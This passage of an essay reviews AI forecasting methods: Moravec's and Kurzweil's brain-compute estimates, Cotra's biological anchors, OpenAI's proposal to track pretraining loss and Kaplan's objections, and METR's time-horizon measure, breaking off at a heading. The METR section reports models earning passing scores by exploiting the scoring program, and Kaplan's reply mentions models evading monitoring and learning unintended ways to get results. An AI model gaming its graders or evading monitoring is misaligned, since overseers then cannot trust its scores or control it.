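Multiplying by volume is the weak step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how the estimate changed. In the early 1970s it was 10^12, from a count of switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. That last change raised the estimate tenfold without any new evidence about what the larger neurons compute.

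Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a thirtieth is the fraction needed to make the brain estimate match Deep Blue's speed, so the check adds little support.

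The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target of 10^14 instructions per second. He didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he estimated when the hardware would cost about $1,000, and concluded that home computers would reach the target before 2030. He expected intelligence to come later than the hardware. His *Rise of the Robots* gave 2050 as the date by which robots with such computers would start to rival people.

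In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, rounds this to 10^16 and forecasts that $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2023. A list of his predictions in the German trade magazine Computerwoche gives 2020 for the same milestone, 2025 for computers able to simulate an entire brain, and 2045 for the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for AI that can do everything a person can.

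Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 times Moravec's, yet both expected hardware to match the brain in the 2020s. Fast exponential growth reduces the effect of such large disagreements on the predicted date. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as both men believed it was doing around 2000, a 100-fold increase takes only 6.6 years. At today's doubling time of 1.7 years, it takes about 11.

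### Whether hardware was holding AI back

Many of the field's founders thought such calculations were irrelevant. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and supervised Moravec's doctorate, believed computers were already powerful enough. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins. Marvin Minsky, another founder, argued in 2001 that nobody had built a machine like HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, because researchers had neglected common-sense reasoning in favour of commercial uses of neural networks and genetic algorithms.

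Moravec replied that AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. As budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, the gains went into cheaper machines for more people. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Programs then began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. On this account, the thirty disappointing years showed only what computers about as powerful as an insect's brain could do. The argument is persuasive about vision and speech, but programs and training data also improved in those years, so hardware doesn't explain all of the progress.

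In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the broader case that over seventy years, general methods that can use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat programs full of expert strategy. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, systems that learned from large datasets beat those that relied on hand-written rules. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers kept building in their own understanding, which helped for a while and then held them back. Current language models, which are neural networks of the kind Minsky had complained about, are the best evidence for Sutton's view.

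This is a good answer to McCarthy and Minsky, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Moravec needed. If more computation helps, ability should rise with it, but it doesn't follow that any particular amount is enough or that the brain's amount is special. People also have to discover methods that use computation well, such as the transformer.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) changed the comparison from running a brain to training one. Ajeya Cotra wrote this draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it became the most influential forecast of its kind. It estimates when a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

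Cotra first estimated the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020. She took 10^15 operations per second as her central figure for the brain and assumed that an artificial design would need about ten times as many. By comparison with existing networks, she put the model's size at around 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute then follows from a product:

operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

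Each second here is a "subjective" second, the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. The middle term is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It takes almost no time to judge a prediction of the next word, but it may take a year to judge a decision about how to run a company. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters. With one data point per parameter and a horizon of 30 seconds, the product is 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 operations.

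Horizon length was Cotra's largest uncertainty, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. She also made three other estimates from biology. The first uses the computing a human brain does while a person grows up. The second uses all the computing done by animal nervous systems over evolution, or 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second per animal, assuming the typical animal is about as complex as a nematode worm. The third, the genome estimate, sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in human DNA, roughly 750 million.

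Cotra then reduced the probability of the lowest values. In 2019 DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 operations for around $1 million. She argued that if so little computation could produce a transformative model, some rich company would already have built one. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 and lowered the probability of values up to 10^27. The table gives her weights, with medians from Epoch AI's summary.

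| Anchor | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

To turn estimates of the computation needed into dates, Cotra forecast three trends. She forecast that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3 = 2.4 each year.

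Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the probabilities to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought that less capable systems could be transformative and that short-horizon training might be enough, and AI had improved faster than she expected.

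### Passing the lifetime threshold

The lifetime anchor is the one that history has tested. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to go from infancy to peak productivity. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

in that time. GPT-3 fell short of this in 2020 by a factor of about three. Training runs passed it around the beginning of 2022. Google's language model PaLM, announced that April, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, according to Epoch AI. As Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported in *PaLM* (2022), it could explain some jokes and write simple programs, and it solved 58% of a set of grade-school maths problems. That was impressive for its time, but far from what an educated adult can do after a lifetime of the same computation.

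Cotra had expected this and raised the threshold about 1,000-fold, to 10^27, before applying the economic argument. GPT-3 had already read as much text as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also inherit useful traits from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces and learn languages. Manufactured things tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Cotra called the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

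GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, has almost reached the raised figure too. But Cotra's thresholds assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust for six years of algorithmic progress. At 3-fold a year, algorithms would have improved by a factor of 729, making Astra's training equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 operations in 2020 terms. This is some 70 times the lifetime median in the table and about 1/150 of the short-horizon median. Astra would still fall between the two medians if algorithmic progress were as slow as 2-fold or as fast as 6-fold a year.

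No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened yet. So either the lifetime anchor was too low, or existing models could already bring about such a change but people haven't had time to put them to use. The second possibility deserves more weight than it did in 2022. In either case, ability rose gradually as training compute grew, with no sudden jump at 10^24 FLOP.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

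Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to when AI will arrive. The amount AI needs depends on how well its builders understand the task. Builders with almost no understanding might have to rerun something like evolution, which would take an enormous amount of computation, while builders who understood a great deal might need far less than a brain uses. He therefore saw no particular reason to expect AI in the year when builders know just enough to match the brain's use of computation and have the hardware to supply it.

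David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422*, later made this problem more concrete by examining how Cotra had estimated the inefficiency of machines relative to brains. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same penalty for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040. If so, her estimate hardly depends on the algorithms of 2020, even though it was the only number meant to link them to the brain.

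Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's forecast gives a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI, not a precise date. This doesn't require Cotra to believe that developers will build it by training one gigantic model with 2020 methods. If that expensive approach would work by some year, developers who found a cheaper one would get there sooner.

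This is a good defence of the high anchors. It gives some reason to doubt that human-level AI must be centuries away, and a new discovery would only bring the date forward. It helps much less with early dates. Cotra gave the 2020s a low probability partly because no company had yet succeeded, which has nothing to do with brains, and partly because she forecast slow growth. She also adopted 2050 as her own median, so she used the result as more than a bound.

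Yudkowsky expected transformative AI before 2050. He thought that if the existing approach was going to take that long, researchers would find a better one first. The blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, but that the new approach hasn't appeared because existing methods improved quickly enough. Since 2024, developers have gained a lot by letting finished models compute for longer before they answer, which partly fits Yudkowsky's expectation because Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training.

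### The record by late 2026

Cotra's forecast is the easiest to check because she published the estimates behind it. By Alexander's account, she came close on both spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer, and a large one by expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%.

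Cotra said at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach the 2012 standard halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative task, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly. Alexander thinks progress was instead slower on image recognition, because the 2012 standard was an easy target with few gains left, while leading language models still had many.

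A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed growth rate of compute. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 operations is 10^11 times GPT-3's 3 × 10^23. At 2.4-fold growth a year, compute would reach that level in 29 years, in 2049, which is close to Cotra's median. Epoch AI's more recent figures, as Alexander reports them, give 10.7-fold growth a year in effective compute. With the same biological assumptions, that rate would take under 11 years and lead to 2031. John Crox made a more careful calculation in 2025 by putting the new figures into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, and the estimate moved to 2030.

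The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic of Cotra's forecast, argued that it rested almost entirely on Moore's law continuing, and added in passing that its numbers for algorithms had little support. The second criticism turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single fixed values for the price and algorithm trends, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. A range for algorithmic progress would have put much more probability on the 2020s and 2030s.

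Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware dates are harder to score because a modern chip's speed depends heavily on the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10^15 for the less precise 4-bit numbers that some AI programs can use. By the 32-bit count, the card is within a factor of two of Moravec's target several years before his deadline. It falls short of Kurzweil's target by either count.

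| Forecast | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 | before 2030 | reached or nearly so |
| Moravec: robots start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | open |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 | missed |
| Kurzweil: computers able to simulate a whole brain | 2025 | missed; no one has mapped a human brain's wiring |
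| Kurzweil: AI does everything a person can | 2029 | open |
| Cotra: transformative AI affordable | 2052 (median) | open, probably too late |

Kurzweil's forecast that AI would match people by 2029 now looks much more reasonable than it did to most researchers when he made it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also predicted the late 2020s. If AI does match people by then, both will deserve credit for making a bold forecast nearly thirty years ahead.

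Even so, a correct date would be weak evidence for the method. When computing power grows fast, very different assumptions lead to similar dates, as happened with Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures for the brain. A date can also be right because errors cancel. Both men based their dates on the price of a machine that could run a mind, and Moravec thought large computers were too valuable to use for this. Companies have since spent billions of dollars on computers to train and run AI. Moravec foresaw that factories would train programs on large machines and copy the results into small ones, but he imagined the large machines would be about 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer. A home computer running at his figure of 10^14 operations per second would need about 300,000 years to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, it will have come from a scale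 of spending that he did not account for in his date.

Sarma and colleagues find that models based on computing trends now put their central estimates in the 2030s, and consider the shift toward earlier dates across several methods a stronger signal than any one method gives. But much of the agreement among the models comes from shared parts, which makes it less reassuring. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later model, GATE, both took their training requirement from Cotra's method, so a mistake in Cotra's anchors would affect all three.

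## Prediction error as a measure of intelligence

Forecasters who compare computers with brains count the computation that goes into a model. Pretraining loss instead measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. It falls when a developer uses more computation or finds better algorithms or data, so nobody has to estimate algorithmic progress separately. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as an industry-wide measure of progress and published the company's figures. The proposal depends on the second premise, that the measured quantity tracks ability.

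### Calculating the loss

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.54. A model that gave the same words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 would have a loss of 1.07. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

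This loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^L. The first model's perplexity is 4.6, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words.

### Scaling laws

Forecasters came to treat loss as important because it falls so regularly as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that loss follows a power law in training compute over more than seven orders of magnitude, as long as the network is a suitable size and there is enough text. The exponent was about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89).

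Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. For a given amount of compute, the network and the text should grow in about equal proportion. Their formula was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between network and text, brings this to 1.86, and another factor of ten brings it to 1.81. Other researchers later corrected the constants, but the shape of the curve has held up.

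Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces loss by less than the one before. If compute and methods improve at a constant exponential rate, a graph of loss against time should slowly flatten. The formulas also contain no term for ability, so a developer can use them to predict a planned model's loss quite accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do.

### Pachocki's case

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of data. He also calls the predictor a compressor. The two are equivalent because an efficient code can store a token predicted with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. For a file of computer code, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 reduces the storage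 needed from about 1.31 bits per token to 1.10, or by 16%.

Prediction error is connected to intelligence because some text is hard to predict well without understanding it. In ordinary prose, grammar and common phrases are enough to guess many words. But to predict the line of code that fixes a fault, a model has to work out, in some form, what the program does and where it goes wrong. Similarly, being able to do an unfamiliar proof helps a model predict the next step. As a model learns the easy patterns, more of its remaining errors should come from text that takes understanding to predict.

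OpenAI's researchers had worked on this assumption for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the team that built that model, quotes the view that "lower test loss means greater intelligence" in ways the speaker found mysterious. The team preferred to test on OpenAI's own codebase because they knew it was not on the internet. A model can predict a public document well because it memorised the text during training, and using a private codebase largely prevents this.

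Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with how capable models seem in practice. He also says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model get at that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. This complicates Pachocki's case, because loss measures only the pretraining.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of company code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These small differences apply to every token. The geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the correct tokens is e^(−L), where L is its loss. This rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4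 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. Because there are so few models, the exact ratio depends on the method, and METR's estimates range from about four to about ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

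The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and were far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed this improvement and concluded that the company's progress had nearly stopped. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

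### How a better predictor can score lower

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

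Kaplan supported this with comparisons between loss and Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

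GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts better than either but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and added its own tests, so the two scales don't match exactly. But Epoch AI's scores of 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3 agree with Anthropic's well enough to rule out a quirk of Anthropic's tests.

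This is because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not. Pretraining teaches a network to continue text as its authors would have, including their mistakes and shortcuts. Reinforcement learning strengthens the habits that lead to right answers, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and trying again after an error. Suppose a pretrained network would solve a problem correctly on 5% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The network may have gained little knowledge, but it has become far more useful. The published loss doesn't reflect this improvement because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning. Pachocki also writes in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, doesn't lower the loss.

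Averaging also hides improvements on rare but important tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a program works, and a better network gives the right choice a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for an older one. The average loss falls by only ln(9)/1,000 ≈ 0.002, as small as the difference between o1 and o3 in the table.

The same table also supports Pachocki's view. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, the better predictor, scores 10 points higher. So lower loss does go with greater ability among models with similar later training. Comparing models by loss doesn't work when their later training differs, as it has for most of the period people want to measure.

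Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the missing part. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained network behind each one, and fitted the equation

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. On Epoch AI's index, it was 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. So about 52% of progress (35% to 75%) would have happened without any better prediction. Epoch AI's figures give a similar split. Its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

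In both calculations, it is hard to separate the effect of lower loss from that of better later training, because newer models tend to have both. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also reports some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would inflate the gain at fixed loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, even the low end of his interval is too large a share for forecasters to ignore.

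### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Under scaling laws, the curve should flatten, so the steep fall needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that research sped up, perhaps with help from AI, in which case the new slope could last or steepen further. Pachocki's post suggests that there could conceivably be a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. Because he places these advances in the future, they are a poor explanation for a break in February 2026, although AI could have given researchers more modest help before then.

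gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used the computing power it had meanwhile acquired for several larger runs. Outside estimates put the length of the biggest runs at three to four months, which leaves room for more than one in the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

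This account fits the graph well. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. If a company stalled and then caught up, its loss would fall more slowly than that average at first and faster later. The account also fits the pause in the largest pretraining runs that Transformer described.

Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. According to Techkoll, METR judges that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A general acceleration in research should appear at both companies, while a stall at OpenAI should appear only there. The evidence therefore favours gw's account for most of the difference in slopes, though the milder change at Anthropic means that some common cause may also have contributed.

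The philosopher Toby Ord raised a third possibility, that the shape of the graph comes from OpenAI's choice of test. He pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, and the test consists of code, so a model could improve on it without becoming a better predictor in general. Ivanov checked for this by measuring loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training cutoff. The three measures correlated strongly, and which one he used made little difference to his result. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models, because nobody outside the company can run the same check on them.

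Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could have a large effect on the loss per token. Suppose a file comes to 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on it, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 920 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total of 900, but its loss per token is now 0.98. That increase of 0.08 is more than the fitted line fell in the three years before 2026. An uncorrected change would have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the early slope too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

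OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. A difference of 0.002 is therefore meaningless, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1, because every model predicts the same text.

These explanations lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the slope since February 2026, 12 to 16 months at the four-year average, and about three years at the old slope. Raschka asks for a graph of loss against training compute instead of date, which would help most in choosing between the explanations. Larger training runs would explain the break if the 2026 models fell on the same smooth curve as the older ones, while better methods or data would explain it if they fell well below that curve.

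### Why the capability indices kept their pace

If loss tracks ability, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement should also speed up gains in test scores. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, though both show breaks at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that the slope of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in the second half of 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both breaks. At OpenAI, then, test scores accelerated while loss was almost flat, and stayed on the same trend when loss later began to improve faster.

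METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they predict and in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score much higher than another with the same loss. The balance between these two strengths has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a score reflects both strengths. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from better use of output tokens, and its gains in 2026 depended more on better prediction.

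The first half of this fits the evidence well. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and the first reasoning tokens. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

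The second half requires a coincidence, because the indices would continue in a straight line only if gains from the use of output slowed by about as much as gains from prediction increased. This could happen because a company has to divide limited staff and computing power between pretraining and later training. A fall in loss from 0.87 to 0.76 may also add less to test scores than the earlier correlation implied. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should rise above their earlier trend in 2026.

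### Which abilities appear at which loss

Yudkowsky, who criticized Cotra's biological anchors, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. A developer can use scaling laws to forecast that next year's model will have a loss of 0.76, but nobody could use them to forecast that a model with that loss would produce new mathematics.

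The remark is right about the level of loss, although forecasts have done a little better than it implies. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes using much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss and its success rate on part of a set of programming problems. Such methods work for tests that small models can already partly pass. They don't help with abilities that no existing model has, and those abilities matter most for a forecast of transformative AI.

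Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 can be read as a first attempt to answer Yudkowsky, since he published it before any OpenAI model was known to have reached it. But "further transformative capabilities" could describe many outcomes, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. It would have been a much better test if he had named specific tasks that models would fail above that range and complete within it.

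Even a good list of that kind might become outdated. In the table above, models with a loss near 0.90 range from 127 to 149 on the index, so an ability may first appear at a higher loss as later training improves. The levels also apply only to OpenAI's code. Each company tests on its own codebase, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves, and even slopes are hard to compare when one company's code is more predictable than the other's.

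### Limits on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a given milestone. Loss has a clear advantage over training compute here because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which can let a company build a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this point in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, but doubted that loss was exactly the right measure.

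According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan has three objections. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change a model's loss through how they train and test it, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning could be more dangerous partly because training a model to obtain results can also teach it to obtain them in ways its developers didn't intend.

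Ivanov gives an extreme example of the second problem. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss, because −ln(0) is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. An auditor would notice this, but a company could make smaller changes to its training data that raise the measured loss and barely affect the finished product. Loss has been a fairly reliable measure partly because developers wanted it to be as low as possible, and a limit would reverse that incentive.

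If ability grows at 52% of its normal pace when loss stays fixed, as he estimates, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would move people and computing power into later training. Ivanov notes that halving the speed may still be better than doing nothing.

Kaplan's alternative is to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI. His alternative is closer to Pachocki's position than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki never meant his limits to depend on loss alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed related measures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how a company divides its computing power. A record of that division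 could show whether a company under a loss limit was moving its effort into reinforcement learning.

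## Task length as a measure of ability

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, based on how long those tasks take people. This is a more direct measure of ability than pretraining loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, and by April 2026 *The New York Times* was comparing the resulting graph to Moore's law.

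The graph shows that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) misreported this as AI getting twice as good. Length here measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model takes. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

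### Timing people and testing models

The original study used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven research problems take eight hours each. In one of the shortest, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every answer.

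To time the tasks, METR hired specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the models and asked them to work as fast as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. The study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

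METR then connects each model to software that lets it use tools, and now runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a passing score by exploiting the scoring program, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. More capable models have a higher a, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

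### A worked example

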